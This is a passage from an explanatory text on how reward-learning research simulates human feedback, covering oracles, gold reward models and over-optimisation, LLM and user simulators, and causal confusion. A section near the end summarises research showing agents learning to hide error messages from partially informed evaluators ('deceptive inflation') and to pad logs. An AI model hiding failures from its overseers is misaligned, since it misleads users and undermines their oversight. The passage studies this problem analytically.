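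In the delivery task, the researchers had supplied the rewards, so they could check whether they had changed only how people expressed their preferences. For a task like scrambling an egg, nobody could tell whether training had made the answers clearer or replaced the labeller's goal with the researcher's. People trained on partial return were also unconvinced by the rule, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

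Closer agreement with the oracle did not reliably lead to better rewards either. People trained on partial return in the same task matched the standard oracle much more often, yet the standard method learned good rewards from their answers less often than from the control group's. The likely reason is again the zero point, since the dataset had few of the early-ending clips that determine it. Adding 50 synthetically labelled pairs with such clips improved the results. The standard method did learn good rewards from people trained on regret, as expected from the analysis of advantages.

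An error-free oracle that adds up rewards is also a poor model to imitate when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. The oracle ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so its answers are the same whether or not the gamble is worth taking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports tests of such gambles on small grids, using four combinations of prize and loss. For two of the combinations, error-free partial-return labels led to near-optimal policies in none of ten tasks. Regret labels led to near-optimal policies in all ten tasks for every combination.

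The risk is greatest when the reward depends on history. A person who values the treasure only if the agent has the key could learn to score "immediate outcomes" and give the treasure full marks every time. Their labels would become more consistent and easier to fit, but would no longer reflect the condition they care about. Training labellers is safer when they already agree with the researcher on what each moment is worth and need only a shared way to combine those values.

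Making the oracle resemble people avoids this risk but creates other problems. A program that labels by regret needs the best possible return from every state. Researchers can calculate this exactly for a small grid, but for a walking robot they would have to estimate it, perhaps with an expert agent trained on the task reward. The fitted weights also suggest that people judge by something between the two rules, so an error-free regret oracle would be another idealisation.

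The choice of oracle matters more for some methods than others. When the researchers trained each method on synthetic labels from the other's preference model, the partial-return method learned more from regret labels than the regret method did from partial-return labels. Labelling the same clips with both kinds of oracle could show whether an experiment's conclusions depend on that choice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could also ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. The judgements of outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

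## How do language-model studies simulate human feedback?

In the delivery task, researchers could state what each move was worth. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so language-model researchers usually train their oracle. They fit a large reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then treat its scores as ground truth and use them to label data for smaller reward models.

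### The gold reward model

The set-up goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their large model, which they called the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It scored two answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

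They wanted to measure over-optimisation, which happens when a system pursues an imperfect reward model so hard that the true reward falls. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, but the gold model can score every answer. In the simplest version, called best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The larger *n* is, the further the chosen answers move from what the language model would normally write. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the average gold score of the chosen answers, relative to the starting model, followed the curve

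$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gold score then falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger proxies reached higher peaks, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

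The curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment doesn't measure the gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want.

They also found no clean rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theory, the gain in gold score is at most

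$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of the gold scores, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Extra comparisons therefore help very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of ln *M* by only 40%. Optimising much harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

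The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, ln *M* explained 99.0%, and the square root of *M* explained 80.3%. These results rule out fast growth but hardly distinguish the two slow curves, though the square root of ln *M* fit the larger proxies better. Drawing the labels at random with the Bradley–Terry formula changed 33.6% of them, but the peak score still grew slowly. The researchers leave a test with human preferences to future work.

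### Simulators that contradict themselves

A gold model that always picks the higher score is more consistent than any group of people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to compare answers. It agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%), but this single judge did not reproduce the over-optimisation that the researchers saw with human labels. To reproduce it, they made the feedback less consistent by using 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts and reversing a quarter of the labels at random. Training methods then ranked almost the same in simulation as with human feedback, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that they evaluated but did not train.

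*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to choose which pairs of answers to show raters, gets the variability from Bradley–Terry sampling instead. The learner used Gemini Nano, a small Google model. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on public human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, it scored the human-preferred answer higher 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness.

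When given the same pair twice, the simulator produced the same label with an average probability of 0.62. A single person would probably be more consistent, so the researchers liken the labels to those from a pool of raters. With these labels, their best method chose pairs of answers that each had some chance of being the best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

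### What 75% agreement implies

Out of 1,000 comparisons about helpfulness, this oracle's choices would differ from the human rater's on 245. Because learners are scored against the oracle, one that copied it perfectly would get full marks despite those 245 differences. A learner that matched the rater every time would agree with the oracle on only 755 and score much lower.

Between these extremes, a learner's agreement with the oracle only loosely determines its agreement with the rater. Suppose a learner agrees with the oracle on 900 of the 1,000 comparisons. It agrees with the rater on 855 if its 100 disagreements with the oracle all correct the oracle's mistakes, and on 655 if they all occur where the oracle was right.

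No oracle could agree with human raters every time, because raters also disagree with one another. Suppose two raters agree 66% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm, and every pair of answers is equally contentious. The more popular answer in each pair then has about 78% support, since 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. A model that always predicted the majority opinion would therefore match an individual rater about 78% of the time. The two studies used different data, so their figures are not directly comparable, but 75% agreement may be close to the best possible.

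The agreement rate alone cannot show how many of the 245 disagreements come from individual raters' quirks and how many from systematic errors in the oracle. Collecting many human judgements of each pair, as Metcalf and colleagues did for the Walker, would separate the two, because only the quirks average out over many raters.

### Why the simulator is larger than the learner

Two years later, an overlapping team, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), used an even bigger simulator. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained language models with 9 billion parameters on labels from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They argue that such a large simulator makes choices far more complex than the behaviour of the models in training. Human choices may also be more complex than the models' behaviour, so their results should be more likely to carry over to people.

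Using a larger language model as the labeller addresses a weakness of the robot experiments, in which the reward model can usually represent the oracle exactly. A 9-billion-parameter model can probably only approximate the larger one.

The two models share other assumptions even when they differ in size. Both give each answer a single score and use the Bradley–Terry formula, so the learner's assumptions about how the labeller chooses are correct by design. The two models may also make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite the substantial correlation between reward models as one reason synthetic results might not transfer.

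The new algorithm matched a standard method trained on 200,000 simulated choices while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues extend the fitted curves to project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices. The same simulator labelled the training data and calculated the win rates behind these figures, so a model that learned the simulator's errors would score higher for reproducing them.

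### What the state of a conversation contains

For a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in their first message and asks for a cake recipe in their fifth. An almond cake is a bad answer because of the first message. But that message is still in the text, so a reward model that reads the whole conversation needs no additional memory.

The problem returns if the user mentioned the allergy in a different conversation last week, or if the software has cut off the beginning of a long conversation. The text may also leave out the user's mood and standards. It can record two failed attempts at an answer without showing how much patience the user has left. Unlike the key, this hidden state also affects what happens next.

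The gold-model experiments mostly avoid these difficulties by scoring single answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues leave longer dialogues to future work.

Earlier sessions can contain a lot of information about a user. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, collected three months of activity from 200 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou and had language models predict what each user would do next. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a case in which the user took an action than to one in which the user did not, where 0.5 is chance. One model's result was 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history. The model had a user profile and a description of the current situation in all three cases.

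This shows that the current situation leaves out a lot of information, but it doesn't show that users' standards change. The history may only reveal fixed tastes, in which case a complete list of those tastes would work just as well. Models also made limited use of long records, as increasing their context window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens did not consistently improve their predictions.

### Simulated users against real ones

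For conversations with several turns, researchers need a simulated user that both writes messages and judges answers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users carried out the same 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The paper's index averages six scores, each out of 100, for communication style, how users share information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings of the agent.

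The behaviour scores compare how often people and simulators do something. If 20% of human messages and 10% of simulated ones contained a complaint, the score for complaints would be 2 × 10 / (20 + 10), or 67%. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 on the whole index, and the best simulator scored 76.0. After the agent made an error, simulated users tended to change approach quietly, whereas people pushed back. Simulated users also gave more favourable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

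The choice of simulator can change how well an agent appears to perform. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

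In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users criticise the assistant at the same moments as real ones. They gave the simulator each of 4,000 recorded ChatGPT conversations up to some point and had it write the user's next message. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the message contained criticism.

The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of simulated criticisms that came where the real user also criticised and the share of real criticisms that the simulator reproduced. A perfect match scores 100. Real users criticised the assistant in 37% of the test turns, so a simulator that criticised it in every turn would score about 54.

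| Simulator | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to act as a user | 57 | 67 | 72 |
| Trained on real users' messages | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Trained on messages and private evaluations | 69 | 73 | 70 |

The smallest prompted model scored barely higher than a baseline that always complains. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at simulating the user, with 79, but it had also labelled the real users' reactions, which may have raised its score.

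The simulators in the table also received a short summary of what the user wanted from the conversation. Without it, the scores in the bottom row fell by 7 to 11 points, so the summary added information that helps to predict a complaint and was missing from the text so far. However, Gemini wrote these summaries from the recorded conversations, so they may have hinted at what came later.

Users also keep many of their judgements to themselves. Someone who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the question. Naous and colleagues therefore trained the simulators in the bottom row to write a private evaluation, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each message. On 909 other conversations that users had rated, the trained simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted simulators. A correlation of 1 would mean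 identical rankings, so the trained simulators were better but still poor guides to how satisfied a user was.

A simulated user can also sound human without judging as the real user would. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator on a person's earlier sessions as well as the current conversation. Human judges then saw a real and a simulated reply and guessed which one the person had written. They picked the simulated reply 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time, the rate expected from chance, in Reddit discussions. A simulated reply can do well on this test if the person could plausibly have written it, even if it gives praise where the person complained.

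### How interests drift

Chen and colleagues also compared how users' interests change from day to day. They sorted the topics of each user's activity into broad categories. For each pair of consecutive days, they divided the number of categories that appeared on both days by the number that appeared on either. Drift is 1 minus this fraction. If a user looks at sport, cooking and news on Monday and sport, cooking and games on Tuesday, the two days have two of four categories in common, so the drift is 0.5.

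The synthetic users in LoCoMo, an artificial dataset of long-running conversations, kept to the same topics far more than real Kuaishou users did. Their average drift was 0.17, compared with 0.63 for the real users. About 83% of a synthetic user's categories over two days appeared on both days, compared with about 37% for a real user. Some of the gap may come from comparing a video app with written conversations.

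Drift can be high even when a user's taste never changes. If a user likes ten topics equally and sees a random five of them each day, the average drift is about 0.65, close to the figure for real users. Conversely, a user could stick to one topic for months while becoming much harder to please, and the measured drift would be zero.

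## When does success against an oracle carry over to people?

Readers of oracle experiments usually infer that a method that recovered the oracle's reward will also recover a person's. This inference needs four premises, which an oracle experiment can satisfy by design.

| Premise | With an oracle | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements have the form that the reward model assumes | Researchers choose the oracle's formula | Nobody knows the formula |
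| The labels contain similar information | Exact, free and as many as the method needs | Few and inconsistent, and usually only comparisons |
| The labelled behaviour is similar | Researchers can balance the data using the oracle's code | People label whatever behaviour the software shows them |
| The score measures what matters | The oracle's reward is the goal by definition | The task reward may miss what people want |

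### Three differences and a missing one

In an appendix, Early and colleagues say their labels differ from human ones in form, sparsity and noise. People find it easier to compare clips or call them good or bad than to state an exact return, and they can label only a small part of the data. Early and colleagues tested only noise, and the models' gradual loss of accuracy gives them "some confidence" that the method will work with human labels. They leave form and sparsity to future work, followed by a test with real people.

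Oracle feedback can contain far more information than human feedback, because of both its form and its quantity. A return in the Key task is a whole number below 100, so it contains at most 6.6 bits of information, and 5,000 returns contain at most about 33,000 bits. A comparison without ties contains at most one bit, so a person who compares 500 pairs provides at most 500 bits.

All three differences concern the information in the labels. An oracle that gave a few hundred noisy comparisons would remove them, but the researchers would still have designed its hidden state and known it was small, whereas a person's hidden state is unknown and may be large. One use the researchers propose is learning gymnastics from judges' scores. If a judge gives no credit for repeating an element, the hidden state has to record which elements the gymnast has already performed, and ten elements allow 1,024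 combinations.

Another of their examples is a robot assistant whose owner's mood varies from day to day. This example does not fit their formula, because a mood can carry over to the next day and affect the owner's instructions.

Kausik and colleagues allow the hidden state to change at random, as a mood might, and bound how much performance a learner loses by not knowing it. Part of the loss comes from learning how the environment behaves. This part grows only polynomially with the length of an episode, but would grow exponentially if the learner treated the whole history as the state. The other part grows with the variety of reward functions the learner has to consider, which is large when little is known about how a labeller's hidden state works.

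### What a researcher wants to conclude

The weakest conclusion is that a method can work in principle, meaning that a given kind of label contains enough information and the algorithm can extract it. An oracle experiment is good evidence for this, and the results of Early and colleagues provide that evidence for return labels and small hidden states.

A stronger conclusion is that the method will also beat the other methods when people provide the labels. This requires the order of the methods to stay the same, though their scores may change. Simulated feedback for language models has preserved rankings well, and the best method in An and colleagues' robot experiments stayed the best with either kind of label. But a ranking is less reliable when one method's advantage comes from sharing an assumption with the oracle. For example, a model with memory should beat a state-based one if the oracle's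 reward depends on history, but if people judge the task state by state, the memory only adds ways for the model to make errors.

The strongest conclusion is that the method will reach a specific level of performance with people, such as 90% of the attainable return after 700 comparisons. This conclusion requires all four premises, and no oracle experiment can establish it. In the 2017 experiments, how useful human labels were compared with the oracle's varied from robot to robot. Human labels were better on the Ant, so a method that fails against an oracle may still succeed with people.

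### Accurate predictions, bad agents

A reward model can predict labels accurately and still train a bad agent, even when the oracle makes no errors. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers produced a range of behaviour by making expert agents act at random some of the time, then labelled pairs of trajectories using the true reward. The reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons and had access to everything the true reward depended on.

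| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The agents that failed the task had still learned to score well on the learned reward. In the reaching task, it gave them an average return of 45, compared with 3 for the successful agents.

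In the feeding data, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The agent then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching data, faster joint movement came with slightly higher rewards, so the agent folded its arm and spun. No recording showed an arm spinning that fast, so there was no label to correct the model's error.

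The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 comparisons presumably came from just 324 trajectories, which form exactly that many pairs. More comparisons of the same trajectories would not have added examples of a spoon behind the patient's head.

In the scratching task, whether a contact earns reward depends on history. A scratch counts only if the contact point has moved far enough since the previous contact and the arm does not press too hard. The researchers made the reward state-based by adding the necessary information from the previous step to the state. The model still failed to learn the reward, even with more data and a larger network, until they added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had just scratched. Adding history to the state lets a model represent such a reward, but the model may still not learn it.

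Withholding information from the reward model similarly reduced performance. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding agent's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed to observe the food.

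Tien and colleagues also tried simulated teachers with flaws like those in *B-Pref*. When the teachers made noisy choices or skipped pairs, the reward models were at least as accurate on new pairs as those trained with the oracle, but the agents performed far worse. Rewards learned from flawed labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the labelled behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour of agents in training.

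The researchers labelled all the behaviour in advance. In the usual loop, a labeller would soon see the spinning arm and give it a low rating. That rating would correct the agent, but it would not guarantee a reward function that works for another agent.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this with the running robot HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They ran the loop with 2,000 synthetic comparisons, froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the original agent trained in the loop, from one million to eight million steps. For each training length, they ran the loop ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward.

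Longer training produced better original agents but worse new ones. The researchers suspect that a well-trained original agent soon fills the dataset with good running, leaving the reward model few examples of how bad running turns into good running, which a new agent needs to learn. HalfCheetah's true reward is simple, essentially forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a complicated goal cannot explain the failure. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

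In another grid world, averaging five reward models hardly changed how well the original agents did. But every new agent trained on the averaged reward did at least as well as its original, while many of those trained on a single model earned almost nothing. Two methods can therefore score equally well on the original agent's performance when only one produces a reward that can be reused. This difference doesn't matter to someone who needs only the original agent and will discard the reward model. But showing that a method *recovers* a reward requires the harder test of training new agents on it.

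### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer methods. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. A standard reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the cubes swapped colours. When the model worked from images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it had mostly learned to prefer red. The effect varied between tasks. When the model did not use images, the swap lowered its accuracy on a cube-pushing task by only about one percentage point.

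Adding a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 60% to 82% for models that learned picking and placing together. A program wrote these reasons, but people can give reasons too, so human feedback can contain at least as much information as an ordinary oracle's. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names the length and style of an answer as features that can mislead a reward model, as colour does here.

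A theoretical result in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) connects these failures to the premise about form. Suppose the best reward function that a model can represent has a mean squared error of ε, and let *C* be larger the less well the data cover the behaviour that matters. For any learning method, there is then some true reward for which the final agent's return falls short by an amount of order

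$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. A typical reward error of 0.01 makes ε equal to 0.0001, and with *C* = 100 the shortfall is of order 0.1. More labels do not reduce this part. If the model can represent the oracle's reward exactly, ε is zero and the problem disappears. With people, nobody knows ε.

Coverage also changes during training. In a small example in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate for the agent's initial behaviour but became less accurate as that behaviour changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the model with more weight on the data most relevant to the current behaviour brought the agent close to the best possible result in three rounds.

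Accuracy is not a good guide to which reward model to use. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement, as measured by the ground truth, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An accuracy measure that ignores some harmless errors usually correlated better with improvement, but still weakly.

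Some errors in a reward model help the agent learn. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 but is rare, while a common answer is worth 0.8 and all others are worth −1. An agent trained on the correct rewards may first learn to give the common answer nearly every time, and then take a very long time to switch to the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the common answer at −1, the agent learns the best answer without first settling on the common one.

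How the reward model is used also matters. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models' accuracy, strongly predict how well the models choose the best of several answers. Results after reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same model family. Reinforcement learning, unlike choosing among existing answers, changes the language model and can lead it to write answers that differ from any the reward model has seen.

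### When the labeller sees less than the agent

The oracles of Early and colleagues used a fact that was missing from the state. Human evaluators often know less than the state contains, because an agent may work with files and websites that they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when such evaluators judge behaviour by what they believe took place.

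In one example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the installation does not appear in the log, the user cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6. If the user thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, they will value it at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. That is better than the −5 for a visible error, so the agent learns from the user's labels to hide errors. Hiding errors is rated worse than showing them only if the user puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83%.

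Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better because the labeller overestimates it more. They also define *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true reward to avoid being underestimated. An agent might fill the log with details that the user doesn't want because a short log could make it look as if the agent had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training on such labels produces an agent that is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal agent looks best to the labeller, the trained agent must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

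Telling the learner what the labeller can see and believes is only a partial remedy. In four small tests with a synthetic labeller, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the labeller's beliefs into account found it three times. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the labels did not fully determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the labels. In practice, researchers would also have to find out what each labeller believes.

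When people see only part of the state, a state-based reward can look history-dependent. A user who saw an error message early on will judge the same final screen differently from one who did not. A reward model with memory could fit these judgements better than a state-based one, and would then more reliably reward an agent for hiding the message. A test against an ordinary oracle would never reveal this problem, because the oracle reads the simulator's state directly and the agent cannot hide anything from it.

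### Should an agent serve a bias or correct it?

A user who rewards a silent log presumably doesn't want the agent to hide errors. The right behaviour is less clear when people have seen everything but give some moments more weight than others. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. They ask whether it should aim for a high peak and a good ending, if those are what raise the ratings, or for a holiday that is equally good throughout.

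Suppose one plan gives a customer seven days worth 7 each, and another gives five days worth 5 each, then one worth 10 and one worth 9. The first plan has the higher total, 49 compared with 44. But a customer who averages the best day and the last day rates the first plan 7 and the second 9.5.

The case for serving the bias is that the rating is the customer's own judgement of the holiday. The researcher's standard weights every day equally, and the customer may never have agreed to it. Someone can reasonably care how a holiday ends, just as readers care how a story ends. People also travel partly for the memories, which last longer than the trip. This last argument is weaker if the influence of peaks and endings fades within weeks, as some psychological evidence suggests, because a rating given on the way home is then a poorer guide to the memory the customer keeps.

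The case for correcting the bias is that the customer also has to live through the five mediocre days. In Kahneman's cold-water experiment, an agent that served the volunteers' choices would have added 30 seconds of pain to give them a better memory. Early and colleagues relate the question to the difference between what people want and what they want to want. A customer who rates holidays by their endings might wish they didn't, and would object to a planner that exploited the habit. An agent can also greatly amplify a small bias. Ordinary holidays vary only a little in how they end, but a planner that optimises ratings could spend almost the whole budget on the last day.

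The case for correction is stronger when labellers are judging work rather than their own experience. If a warehouse robot breaks boxes in the first half of a clip, the boxes stay broken however well the clip ends. Few people who hire the robot would want it to be careless early on just because labellers tend to forget the beginning.

However, correcting a bias requires knowing which part of a judgement is biased, and it is often impossible to tell from labels alone how much a moment is worth and how much weight the labeller gives it. An agent that treats every effect of order as a mistake could also discard a real requirement, such as fetching the key before the treasure. The planner could instead show customers both holidays day by day, with the totals, and ask which they would want it to book. It would then have a reason to serve the preference of customers who still choose the better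 ending, and customers who switch would have asked for the correction themselves.
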